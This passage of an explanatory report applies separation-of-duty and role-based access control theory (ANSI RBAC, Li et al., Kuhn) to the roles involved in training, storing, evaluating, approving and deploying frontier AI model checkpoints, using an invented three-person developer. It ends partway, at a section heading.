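# Static and dynamic separation of duty for training, evaluating and releasing frontier AI models

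## What does it mean to separate duties at an AI developer?

Separation of duty is the practice of dividing a sensitive task among several people so that no one of them can complete it alone. Banks and armies relied on it long before computer scientists wrote about it. A clerk who can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay the supplier can steal by paying for goods that never existed. The clerk can also lose the company a lot of money through an honest mistake, because nobody else checks the work. If someone else handles the payment, the clerk needs a partner to steal, and a colleague has a chance to catch the mistake.

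At a frontier AI developer (a company that trains models near the limit of what AI can currently do), the jobs comparable to ordering and paying are training models, storing them, testing them for dangerous abilities, deciding whether to release them and putting them into service. One employee can probably combine some of these jobs safely but not others, and working out which ones requires a few terms from computer security.

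### Two keys and four steps

Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, remarked in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is sturdier and more flexible than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder reported the remark in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975 and explained why it holds. The lock's owner can keep the keys apart and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for them, so a single accident or betrayal is not enough to open it. They called this principle "separation of privilege" and gave as examples the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the right command. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, believe the principle first appeared in the computer security literature in the 1975 paper.

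David Clark and David Wilson carried the idea from locks to office procedure in 1987. Their example, as Li and colleagues retell it, is a company buying goods, and it has four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice when it arrives and check it against the order.
3. Verify that the goods have come and that they match the invoice.
4. Authorise the payment.

The strictest arrangement would give each of the four steps to a different person. Li and colleagues think this may be too strict, since letting the person who placed the order also log the invoice does little harm. They propose instead that the four steps take at least three people, and that whoever orders the goods must not authorise payment for them.

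A *separation requirement* is the aim that a given task must need at least k different people, such as "at least three people". An *exclusion rule* is a mechanism for reaching that aim by limiting which jobs one person may combine. Li and colleagues rightly complain that the literature often conflates the two, since a company can have the mechanism and still miss the aim. If somebody has attached all four purchasing powers to a single job, one person can hold all four without breaking a rule against combining jobs.

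Clark and Wilson also had a reason for splitting tasks that was largely unrelated to theft. A computer can check that the invoice record agrees with the order record, but not that the goods are in the warehouse, so the company has different people carry out and record different parts of the transaction. Similarly, a database can confirm that someone filed a passing safety result for an AI model, but nobody can tell from the database alone whether the tester seriously tried to find problems.

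### Roles, permissions and sessions

In a sizeable organisation, people join, leave and change jobs too often for anyone to write exclusion rules for each person. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches the rules to jobs instead. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gives the example of a hospital where a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that power on to a nurse, and a pharmacist may dispense medicine but not prescribe it. When someone moves to a new job, an administrator removes one role and grants another, which updates the person's permissions and restrictions.

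The standard version is ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), which builds the model out of a few parts.

- A *user* is a human being. ANSI concedes that the concept could stretch to machines and "intelligent autonomous agents", and leaves them out for simplicity.
- A *permission* is approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, for instance to write files in a particular folder.
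- A *role* is a named job function. Administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to roles. One user can hold many roles, and many users can hold the same role.
- A *session* is one period of use of the system by one user. Within it the user switches on some or all of the roles he or she holds, which is *role activation*.

Holding a role and using it are therefore separate matters. A user u may activate a role in a session s only if an administrator has assigned u to that role, and the permissions available in the session are those of the active roles put together:

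$$\text{permissions}(s) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{active}(s)} \text{permissions}(r)$$

Permissions need to cover operations, not just files. Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that a bank teller entering a deposit and a supervisor correcting one may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but each may run a different procedure. Likewise, an engineer saving a new model and an administrator moving it to another disk both use the same file, so a rule about who can open it would not distinguish between the two operations.

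ANSI's standard has two kinds of exclusion rule. A static rule (*static separation of duty*, SSD) limits which roles one person may hold, and the system checks it when an administrator assigns a role. A dynamic rule (*dynamic separation of duty*, DSD) limits which of those roles a person may activate in one session. Other writers add a third kind that the standard lacks, *history-based separation*, in which the system checks what a person has already done to an object before allowing the next step on it.

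RBAC doesn't automatically provide any of these. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues), the 2001 draft that preceded the standard, required every conforming product to let a user exercise several roles at once. ANSI made both static and dynamic separation-of-duty rules optional, so a developer can buy a conforming RBAC system and still have no separation of duty.

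The rules also don't stop two people who agree to cheat together. ANSI says separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud and major errors cannot happen *without* such collusion. The usual precaution against collusion, it says, is to give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. Two researchers on the same team with the same deadline are therefore a weaker check than the rule suggests.

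### The life of a checkpoint

An AI developer most needs to guard its models' *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in one or more files. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the two products' testing and safeguards, gives a fair idea of what happens to checkpoints between the first training run and release to customers.

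Training comes first. Anthropic trained the model on text from the internet, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. It saved snapshots along the way, including "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards. The danger at this stage is tampering. Saltzer and Schroeder class unauthorised modification as sabotage and note that a saboteur doesn't need to see what he changes. An engineer with write access could replace a good checkpoint with a doctored one, or with the wrong one by mistake.

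Next comes storage, where the worry is theft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as one of two main sources of danger from models in internal use, for two reasons: the model is a powerful tool in a malicious employee's hands, and it is itself worth stealing. A thief with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to strip out its safety measures, and the developer has no further control over it. (The same paper judges that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one already on public offer, so the worry does not end at release.)

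Insiders do steal from AI developers. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reports that, according to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) describes the stolen material as chip designs and the software that runs large training systems. He did not take model weights. The case is good evidence that one employee of a rich and technically capable company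 can copy valuable files for most of a year, but it doesn't show how well developers guard their checkpoints.

At the evaluation stage, someone can skip a test or soften it. Anthropic found that some of its biological and chemical weapons tests understated what the model could do because the model refused to answer, so it took the careful option and used scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of them. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring result could instead soften the tests by running them on the version that refuses, and mislead readers while reporting every score accurately. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and it also engages outside testers whose findings feed into the launch decision.

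Then somebody has to approve the release. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Approval can fail because the person signing off has no authority to do so or, less obviously, because the approver relies on results from a different checkpoint. Participants in Anthropic's human-run biology and chemistry exercises generally worked with an earlier snapshot, which the company describes as representative. It may well have been, but a person had to make that judgement and the approver had to trust it.

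Deployment is the last step, and even an approved checkpoint can be released improperly at this stage. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable carries extra safeguards for the general public, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. An employee who deployed the right weights with the wrong safeguards would have made an unauthorised release without changing the checkpoint.

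Most of these failures don't require a break-in. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the "intruder" may be one of its legitimate users. At an AI developer, that means someone whose job already gives them part of the access an intruder would need.

### Seven roles and three people

This report uses an invented developer to make the later arguments easier to follow. The example does not describe how any real company arranges its staff. The developer has seven roles, each with one permission, and a closely related pair of operations counts as one permission.

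| Role | Permission | Misuse to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Write checkpoints | Saving a doctored checkpoint |
| Evaluator | Run and record safety tests | Recording a pass after a feeble test |
| Release Approver | Sign a release | Signing for a checkpoint nobody tested |
| Deployer | Put a signed checkpoint into service | Serving it with the wrong safeguards |
| Storage Administrator | Change access rules and copy files in weight storage | Copying the weights out, or letting someone else in |
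| Key Custodian | Allow use of decryption keys | Unlocking a copy for a thief |
| Log Keeper | Manage audit records | Erasing the trace |

The first four roles cover the ordinary path to release and resemble Clark and Wilson's four purchasing steps fairly closely. The other three protect the file. If the developer encrypts its stored weights, the Storage Administrator can copy them but needs the Key Custodian, who has no copy, to decrypt them. This arrangement is much like Needham's pair of keys. The Log Keeper is a separate role because a record of a theft is useful only if the thief cannot edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo the records of his tampering.

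Ana, Ben and Chen work at this developer. If the three had to fill all seven roles, at least one would hold three or more, so a small team must combine roles and can only choose which ones. Suppose Ana is a Trainer and her manager wants her to be an Evaluator too. Under a static rule covering those two roles, the system refuses the assignment. Under a dynamic rule, she may hold both roles but not activate both in the same session. Under a history-based rule, she may test the checkpoints that Ben trained but not those she trained herself.

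### Least privilege and two-person approval

Separation of duty gets confused with least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access the job requires. Separation of duty instead sets how many people a task requires. If Ana's job is to train models *and* approve their release, least privilege allows her both roles, and only a separation requirement would stop her from holding both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists the two as distinct safeguards for a developer that gives outside evaluators access to its systems.

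Two-person approval requires two people to authorise a single operation. Saltzer and Schroeder's nuclear weapon is an example, since both officers give the command for the same act, while in the purchasing example different people perform different acts. The terminology is confusing because Li and colleagues give "the two-man rule" as an old term for separation of duty in general. The difference matters in practice for an act with only one step, such as copying a file of unencrypted weights. The developer can't divide that step between Ana and Ben, so it has to require both of them to approve the copy.

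## When does a static rule guarantee that two people are needed?

The invented developer wants to ensure that nobody can train a checkpoint, test it and approve its release alone. A static rule guarantees this only if every combination of roles it lets one person hold lacks at least one permission the task needs. A developer can obey every exclusion rule it has written and still fail because one role is badly designed.

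### The number in the rule

ANSI defines a static rule as a pair (rs, n). Here rs is a set of roles, and n is a whole number no smaller than 2 and no larger than the number of roles in the set. No user may hold n or more roles from the set. In symbols, if SSD is the collection of all such rules:

$$\forall (rs, n) \in SSD,\ \forall t \subseteq rs:\quad |t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \bigcap_{r \in t} \text{assigned\_users}(r) = \emptyset$$

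In other words, no one may hold n or more roles from the set.

Earlier RBAC models only had rules about pairs of roles. ANSI considered that too restrictive, so its rules use a set of roles of any size and a separate number n, and nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. A larger n therefore makes a weaker rule. Take the set {Trainer, Evaluator, Release Approver}. With n = 2, nobody may hold two of the three roles, so the developer needs three people to fill them. With n = 3, nobody may hold all three, but one person may hold two, so the developer needs only two people.

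In general, each person may hold at most n − 1 roles out of a set of m, so the smallest number of people who can fill the whole set is m/(n − 1), rounded up:

$$\left\lceil \frac{m}{n-1} \right\rceil$$

For the invented developer's seven roles this gives the following.

| n | Most roles one person may hold | Fewest people who can fill all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
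| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |

The choice of which roles a static rule covers matters as much as the choice of n. If Ana, Ben and Chen have to fill all seven roles, the strictest rule they can satisfy is n = 4. That rule guarantees that the whole operation needs at least three people, but it lets one person hold any three roles, including Trainer, Evaluator and Release Approver, which are probably the three the developer was most worried about.

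ANSI's own example has a similar problem. In it, an organisation forbids anyone to hold three of the four roles in its purchasing function. If each role covers one of Clark and Wilson's four steps, two people with two roles each can complete them all. Li and colleagues wanted those steps to require at least three people, with different people handling ordering and payment. ANSI's rule ensures neither, since two people are enough and one of them could hold both the ordering and payment roles.

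### Limits on how many people hold a role

ANSI calls n the "cardinality" of the rule. Other writers use the same word for a different number. In 1998 Gavrila and Barkley, in *Formal Specification for Role Based Access Control User/Role and Role/Role Relationship Management*, described an administration tool for an early RBAC model from NIST, the US standards agency. In their tool the cardinality of a role is the largest number of users who may have it:

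$$|\text{authorized\_users}(r)| \le \text{cardinality}(r)$$

A new role starts with no limit on how many people can hold it, and an administrator can set one later. The tool stores exclusions between roles separately from these limits. In Gavrila and Barkley's example bank, nobody may be both a teller and an internal auditor, however many tellers the bank employs.

ANSI's n limits the number of roles per person, while Gavrila and Barkley's number limits the number of people per role. The second limit does not separate duties. A developer could allow only one Release Approver and give the role to Ana, who is also a Trainer. The limit may still be worth having, because fewer approvers means fewer people to bribe or impersonate, but it sets a maximum where separation of duty needs a minimum. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) write both in one notation in *The Authorization Policy Existence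 Problem*. A limit of t people on a role r is ({r}, ≤, t), and a requirement for at least p people across a set of roles is ({r₁, …, r_q}, ≥, p).

ANSI's standard has no rule for limiting how many users can hold a role. Li and colleagues note that its only constraints are static and dynamic exclusion rules. The standard's command for assigning a user to a role checks that both exist, that the user doesn't already have the role, and that the static rules would still hold afterwards, but it doesn't count the role's members. A developer that wants at most two Key Custodians must look for a product that goes beyond the standard, or keep count some other way.

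### Requirements are about groups of people

Li and colleagues define a separation requirement, the aim behind the exclusion rules, precisely enough to test. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to p_q, and the developer wants it to take at least k people, where k is more than 1 and no more than q. The requirement holds if no k − 1 users have all of those permissions between them:

$$\forall u_1, \dots, u_{k-1}:\quad \bigcup_{i=1}^{k-1} \text{permissions}(u_i) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \dots, p_q\}$$

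This formula describes what a group of people can do together, without referring to roles, whereas an exclusion rule restricts which roles one person can have. Whether the rule enforces the requirement depends on the permissions administrators have attached to each role, and those can change while the rule stays the same.

Li and colleagues give the example of an office where Alice holds the Warehouse and Finance roles, Bob holds Accounting and Quality, and Carl holds Engineering. Engineering and Quality both include permission to order goods. Nobody can complete a purchase alone. But Bob can place the order and log the invoice, and Alice can check the goods and pay, so two people can complete a purchase that should require three. An auditor who examined each employee separately wouldn't notice this.

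The office can fix it with three exclusion rules:

- Nobody may hold two of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance. Since receiving goods, logging invoices and paying each belong to one of these roles, the task now takes three people.
- Nobody may hold both Engineering and Finance.
- Nobody may hold both Quality and Finance.

The last two rules keep ordering separate from payment. The office needs both because Engineering and the quality inspectors can each place orders. If it had overlooked the inspectors, its rule for Engineering would still have looked sensible, but a quality inspector who also handled payments could have ordered and paid alone.

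Li and colleagues say that a set of rules *enforces* a requirement if the requirement holds under every assignment of people to roles that the rules allow. This is stricter than checking that today's assignments meet the requirement. If Ana isn't an Evaluator today only because nobody has asked for it, the requirement may hold now but fail after the next reorganisation.

The requirement holds trivially if nobody has one of the permissions. For example, a developer with no Release Approver meets it but can't release anything. Bergé and colleagues rule this out by requiring every resource to have at least one authorised user. The definition also covers only the permissions people have at the same moment, so someone who changes roles halfway through a task can get around it. History-based rules address this problem.

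### Matching the rule to the requirement

Suppose for now that each permission belongs to exactly one role. The developer can then choose n to suit the number of people it wants. Li and colleagues call a rule *precise* if it is strong enough to enforce the requirement and, provided every role has somebody in it, never refuses an arrangement that the requirement would have allowed. They prove that precision is possible in two cases:

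- If k roles should take k different people, use n = 2.
- If a set of roles should take at least two people, set n to the size of the set.

The Trainer, Evaluator and Release Approver roles fit one case or the other, depending on whether the developer wants to require three people or two. For any requirement in between, Li and colleagues prove that no set of exclusion rules is precise, meaning that any set that enforces the requirement also forbids something harmless.

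The four roles on the path to release (Trainer, Evaluator, Release Approver and Deployer) show why. Suppose the developer wants to require three people. If it forbids anyone to hold two of the four roles (n = 2), it needs four people, and if it only forbids anyone to hold three (n = 3), two people are enough. Li and colleagues' algorithm for generating the least restrictive single rules gives four options here. In each, the developer picks three of the four roles and forbids anyone to hold two of them.

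If it picks Trainer, Evaluator and Release Approver, and leaves Deployer free to combine with any other role, the task takes at least three people. But the rule also forbids making Ana both Trainer and Evaluator when Ben is the only Release Approver and Chen the only Deployer, even though that also involves three people. The other options forbid different combinations. For all seven roles and three people, the same algorithm produces 57 alternative rules.

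The mathematics gives no basis for choosing among the 57, because it treats every role as equally dangerous. A developer has to decide which pairs it considers most dangerous, and can then write a separate two-person requirement for each, as Li and colleagues did for ordering and payment.

### Complete and partial exclusion

Everything gets harder once several roles can carry the same permission. In 1997 Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, worked out how permissions have to be distributed for exclusion rules to do their job. He started from a *safety condition*. Let C[t] be the permissions that a sensitive task t needs, M[i] the users who have role i, and P[i] the permissions of role i. Then for every such task and every user u:

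$$C[t] \not\subseteq \bigcup_{i\,:\,u \in M[i]} P[i]$$

No user's roles may add up to the whole task. This is the same as Li and colleagues' requirement with k = 2.

Kuhn saw that making two roles mutually exclusive may not be enough to guarantee that two people are needed. Suppose roles P and Q exclude each other, and Q carries permissions b and c. If role R also carries b and role S also carries c, someone in P can hold R and S and get both of Q's permissions without breaking the rule.

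He therefore distinguished two ways of arranging permissions.

*Complete exclusion* means that if a role excludes any other role, none of its permissions may appear in any other role in the system.

*Partial exclusion* means only that each of the two excluded roles has at least one permission that the other lacks. The two roles may share their other permissions, and roles outside the pair may have any of their permissions.

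Complete exclusion, applied when administrators assign roles, is enough to ensure the safety condition. If a task's permissions are split between two roles that exclude each other, complete exclusion means that each permission belongs to only one role. A person would therefore need both roles to get all the permissions, which the rule forbids. They can't get b and c through R and S instead, because R and S can't include those permissions.

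Partial exclusion is necessary but not sufficient to guarantee that two people are needed. A pair rule needs it because, if the Evaluator role contained everything in the Trainer role, an Evaluator could already do a Trainer's work, and forbidding the combination would achieve nothing. It isn't sufficient because it doesn't restrict third roles, so the P and Q example can satisfy partial exclusion and still let one person do everything.

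Kuhn assumes in the proof that somebody has already divided the task between mutually exclusive roles. If a developer declares Trainer and Storage Administrator exclusive but puts the entire release task into another role, the safety condition fails even though complete exclusion holds. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that Kuhn shows what exclusion can do in principle but gives no way to tell whether a particular company's rules enforce its requirements.

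Kuhn also proved that a system with even one pair of mutually exclusive roles can't have an all-powerful role, traditionally called "root". Many RBAC systems let one role *inherit* another, so that anyone with the senior role also counts as a member of the junior one. In Gavrila and Barkley's bank, for instance, a financial adviser is automatically an account representative and an employee. If a role inherited both Trainer and Release Approver, its holder would be a member of both, which the exclusion rule forbids. So no role can inherit two roles that exclude each other, and a root role would inherit every role in the system.

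(The reverse arrangement is fine. Two exclusive roles can both inherit a common basic role, such as the "employee" role in Kuhn's hospital example.)

That result protects a developer less than it seems to, because it covers only roles that gain power by inheritance. Complete exclusion would also stop an administrator from building an equivalent role by hand, since the permissions may not appear twice, but ANSI's standard doesn't require complete exclusion.

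### The Research Lead

Suppose the invented developer has made the Trainer, Evaluator and Release Approver roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold two of them. Each role carries one permission: write for Trainer, evaluate for Evaluator and approve for Release Approver. Training, testing and approving a checkpoint then takes three people.

Then the company promotes some senior staff. They review test results and sign off on minor releases, so they keep asking for access. An administrator creates a role called Research Lead with the evaluate and approve permissions. Ana is already a Trainer. The administrator makes her a Research Lead as well, and the system accepts it.

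Ana now has all three permissions, but she hasn't broken the exclusion rule because she holds only one of the three roles it covers. She can train a checkpoint, record that it passed its safety tests and approve its release by herself.

None of this requires a malicious administrator or a software bug. In ANSI's standard, the system checks static rules when an administrator assigns a user to a role, makes one role inherit another, or creates or tightens a rule. The command that attaches a permission to a role checks only that both exist. An administrator can therefore weaken the separation requirement with a command that never checks the exclusion rule, and the rule doesn't apply when Ana later receives the role.

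If the administrator had instead made Research Lead inherit Evaluator and Release Approver, ANSI's rules for hierarchies would have counted every Research Lead as a member of both, and the system would have refused to give the role to anybody. Gavrila and Barkley's tool is stricter and doesn't allow a role to inherit two exclusive roles at all. The job description is the same in each case, so the developer's safety depends on which of two administrative commands somebody used, and I doubt many managers would check.

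### Finding the gap with logic

Li and colleagues show how to look for such gaps systematically, by checking whether one imaginary person could get every permission without breaking a rule. Each role has a variable that is true if this person holds the role: T for Trainer, E for Evaluator, A for Release Approver and L for Research Lead. Each permission and each exclusion is then written as a clause, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

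| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | To write checkpoints, the person must be a Trainer |
| E ∨ L | To evaluate, the person must be an Evaluator or a Research Lead |
| A ∨ L | To approve, the person must be a Release Approver or a Research Lead |
| ¬T ∨ ¬E | Nobody is both Trainer and Evaluator |
| ¬T ∨ ¬A | Nobody is both Trainer and Release Approver |
| ¬E ∨ ¬A | Nobody is both Evaluator and Release Approver |

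If some assignment of true and false values makes all six clauses true, the rules don't enforce the requirement, and that assignment shows how to get around them.

Here T has to be true, because only Trainers can write checkpoints. Then ¬T ∨ ¬E forces E to be false, and ¬T ∨ ¬A forces A to be false. With E false, E ∨ L can be true only if L is true. So there is exactly one solution:

$$T = \text{true}, \quad L = \text{true}, \quad E = \text{false}, \quad A = \text{false}$$

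That is Ana's pair of roles.

Making Trainer and Research Lead exclusive too fixes this by adding the clause ¬T ∨ ¬L. T must still be true, so L must now be false. E must still be false, for the same reason as before. E ∨ L is therefore false, so the seven clauses have no solution. However an administrator assigns roles, one person can't get all three permissions unless someone edits the roles' permissions again.

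This small case doesn't require algebra. A person who wants all three permissions needs at most one role for each, since extra roles can only add violations. One role carries write, two carry evaluate and two carry approve, so there are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 combinations to check.

| Source of write | Source of evaluate | Source of approve | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Evaluator | Release Approver | Refused | Refused |
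| Trainer | Evaluator | Research Lead | Refused | Refused |
| Trainer | Research Lead | Release Approver | Refused | Refused |
| Trainer | Research Lead | Research Lead | Allowed | Refused |

Before anyone created the Research Lead role, the task took three people. After the repair, two are enough, because Ana can be the Trainer and Ben the Research Lead, without Chen. This is a problem only if the developer wanted to require three people, and the next result shows that no further exclusion rule will make the third person necessary again.

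### When no exclusion rule can help

If the developer also creates a Chief Scientist role and attaches write, evaluate and approve to it directly, anyone with that role can do the entire task alone. An exclusion rule can't prevent this, because n is at least 2 and the Chief Scientist holds only one role. In the logical version, the new role adds a variable C to each of the three permission clauses. Setting C to true and every other variable to false makes all three clauses true. It also satisfies every possible exclusion clause, because each one lists at least two roles and is true if the person lacks any of them.

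Li and colleagues prove more generally that exclusion rules can't enforce a requirement of k people if some k − 1 roles together carry all the permissions and none of those roles inherits from another. The developer could give each of these roles to a different person, and those k − 1 people would have all the permissions without anyone holding two roles.

For k = 2 this is the Chief Scientist. For k = 3 it is the Trainer and the Research Lead, whose permissions together cover the task. (The condition about inheritance is there because an administrator can make a senior role exclusive with the junior role it inherits, after which nobody can hold the senior role. That solves the problem by abolishing the job.)

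Li and colleagues show that pair rules are enough in every other case. At worst, the developer can make every pair of roles exclusive, so that each person can hold only one role, but this is usually far too strict.

The remedy for the Chief Scientist role is to remove at least one of its permissions. Some researchers have proposed constraints on permissions themselves, and Li and colleagues mention a type that declares two permissions mutually exclusive, so that no role or user may have both. If the invented developer had declared write and approve exclusive, it could not have created the Chief Scientist role or made Ana a Research Lead. This seems to me to fit the aim better than any rule about role names. ANSI's standard doesn't offer this type of constraint, so a developer would have to build or buy it separately.

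### How hard it is to check

A company with four relevant roles can check its rules on paper, but a big company needs a program, and the check may be computationally hard. Li and colleagues found that the three questions they studied differ a lot in difficulty.

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case | When the answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people we have now meet the requirement? | coNP-complete in general, easy for k = 2 | When a user gains a role, a role gains a permission, or one role inherits another |
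| Do the people we have now obey the exclusion rules? | Easy | When a user gains a role, or one role inherits another |
| Do the exclusion rules enforce the requirement for any staff list? | coNP-complete, even for pair rules and k = 2 | When a role gains one of the task's permissions, or one role inherits another |

When a question is *coNP-complete*, a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For the question about current staff, the proof is a list of k − 1 people who together have all the permissions. Finding that list may take very long, because nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which researchers have sought them for decades.

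Li and colleagues prove this for the question about current staff using set covering, the classic hard problem of deciding whether you can choose B sets from a collection that together contain every element. They turn each element into a permission and each set into a person with those permissions, then ask whether the task needs at least B + 1 people. A program that always answered the staffing question quickly would also solve set covering quickly.

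The difficulty disappears when the developer requires only two people, because the program can add up each user's permissions and check whether anyone has the full set. Checking exclusion rules is similarly easy for any n. Each rule concerns one person at a time, so when an administrator gives Ana a role, the program needs to check only Ana's roles.

Deciding whether a set of pair rules guarantees that two people are needed is coNP-complete. Li and colleagues call this result surprising. Companies use pair rules because they are simple, and a two-person requirement is the simplest separation-of-duty requirement. They say the result "casts doubts on the effectiveness" of a method that researchers had accepted for years without asking whether it enforces the requirement.

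The difficulty comes from permissions that several roles share. In the proof, each permission belongs to three roles, so someone trying to cheat has three ways to get it, and each added permission triples the number of combinations. Complete exclusion removes this difficulty for a two-person requirement, because each permission then comes from only one role. Requirements for larger groups can still be hard to check, even with complete exclusion. Li and colleagues show that deciding whether pair rules force a set of roles to be divided among at least four people is as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The roles are the points, the exclusions are the connections and the people are the colours.

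### What this means for a real company

For a sense of scale, Li and colleagues use a bank that Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, described in 2001. It had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, or roughly one role for every 31 users. (NIST describes the bank as having over 50,000 employees and 1,400 branches.)

To check a two-person requirement, a program would go through the 40,000 users once, which takes little time. For three people, the obvious method is to try every pair of users, or about 800 million pairs. For four people, it is to try every group of three, or about 10.7 trillion groups. Li and colleagues are describing this growth when they say that the running time is exponential in k.

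Checking the rules rather than the staff involves only the roles, so for a two-person requirement the logical version needs one variable for each of the bank's 1,300 roles. Programs called SAT solvers search for solutions to clauses like the ones above, and Li and colleagues point out that good solvers answer most instances efficiently. The bank could also run this check less often, because the permissions of a role change more rarely than people join or change jobs. But checking the staff directly is simpler and, for two people, fast enough to repeat after every change.

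The worst cases also look unlike anything an AI developer would need to check. All the hardness proofs rely on tasks with ever more permissions or roles. Training, evaluating and approving a checkpoint needs three. Bergé and colleagues explain the general principle, known as *fixed-parameter tractability*. A problem that is hard overall can be manageable if the hard part depends only on some quantity k that stays small, so that the running time is at most proportional to

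$$f(k) \cdot p(n)$$

where n is the total size of the input, p is a polynomial and f may grow as fast as it likes.

The small quantity here is the number of permissions in the task. Each of the bank's 40,000 users either has or lacks each of three permissions, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. Users with the same pattern are interchangeable here, so the program can sort everyone into eight groups and compare the groups instead of checking 800 million pairs of users. The invented developer's seven permissions give only 128 patterns.

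Checking whether the rules require two people gets easier in the same way. As in the Research Lead example, a cheat needs at most one role per permission. If each of the three permissions belonged to ten of the bank's roles, a program could test all 1,000 combinations in a fraction of a second.

A developer therefore can't reasonably use intractability as an excuse. I would have it run the direct two-person check whenever an administrator changes a user's roles or a role's permissions. I would also keep the exclusion rules, since they are quick to check and tell administrators in advance what they may not do. Li and colleagues are more cautious. They think generating the rules automatically from the requirement is the most promising approach, but they say a firm comparison would need data from real systems, which they didn't have.

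It is harder to list the right permissions. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but this is often false at an AI developer. The Storage Administrator in the invented company is allowed to change access rules, so he can give himself the write permission at any time. A program that compares his listed permissions with the three in the requirement will not detect a problem until he does.

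## What does a session rule prevent, and what does it leave open?

Ana, Ben and Chen can't give each of their seven roles to a different person, so any static rule they adopt has to let people combine some of them. A dynamic rule allows the combination and limits which roles a person uses together. ANSI writes it as the same kind of pair (rs, n) as a static rule, but the system counts the roles that are active in a session, not the roles a person holds:

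$$\forall (rs, n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS:\quad |\text{active}(s) \cap rs| < n$$

With rs = {Trainer, Release Approver} and n = 2, Ana may hold both roles but may not activate both in the same session.

### What the system checks

Under ANSI's standard, the system applies dynamic rules at two moments. When Ana opens a session, it checks that she holds every role she starts with and that those roles together obey every dynamic rule. When she adds a role later, it checks that the session belongs to her, that she holds the role, and that adding it to her active roles would not break a dynamic rule. If she has Trainer active and asks for Release Approver, the count would reach 2, so the system refuses. If she drops Trainer and asks again, the system accepts.

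ANSI gives the example of a shop employee who is both a Cashier and a Cashier Supervisor. A supervisor may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To switch to supervisor, the employee must first drop the Cashier role, which forces her to close the drawer.

The system also rejects an administrator's attempt to create or tighten a dynamic rule if any open session would break it. If Ana has both roles active, the developer must get her to deactivate one before it can introduce the rule.

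### Two sessions at once

It is less clear whether the rule covers two sessions one user has open at once. The explanatory text in clause 5.3.2 of ANSI's standard says the rule limits the roles a user can activate "within or across a user's sessions", and an annex repeats the phrase. That suggests Ana couldn't work as a Trainer in one window and a Release Approver in another.

The formula, though, allows Ana to open two windows with one role each, because it and the two checks look at only one session at a time. Nothing else in the standard rules out the second window, since a user may have one or more sessions. *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, a separate paper by the same Li with Byun and Bertino, also treats the rule as covering one session. ANSI ties conformance to the specification of the commands, so a vendor can sell a conforming product that gives Ana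 both windows. Vendors may add stricter checks, so a developer should test whether a product blocks the second window before relying on it to do so.

Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, gave the two readings separate names in 1999. *User-based* dynamic separation pools the roles active in all of a user's current sessions. *Session-based* dynamic separation takes each session by itself. If C is a set of conflicting roles, the user-based rule is

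$$\forall u:\quad \Big|\Big(\bigcup_{s \,\in\, \text{sessions}(u)} \text{active}(s)\Big) \cap C\Big| \le 1$$

and the session-based rule is

$$\forall s:\quad |\text{active}(s) \cap C| \le 1$$

ANSI's formula with n = 2 is the session-based rule, while the phrase "or across" describes something closer to the user-based one.

The user-based rule is stricter, but it still covers only the present. Ahn and Sandhu's functions describe the system at a single moment, so a session drops out of the count as soon as Ana closes it. (They say their language could express rules about history if someone extended it to handle time.)

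| How Ana tries to use Trainer and Release Approver | Session-based rule | User-based rule | Static rule on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one session | Refused | Refused | She can't hold both |
| In two sessions open at once | Allowed | Refused | She can't hold both |
| In one session after another | Allowed | Allowed | She can't hold both |

### Why not just use static rules?

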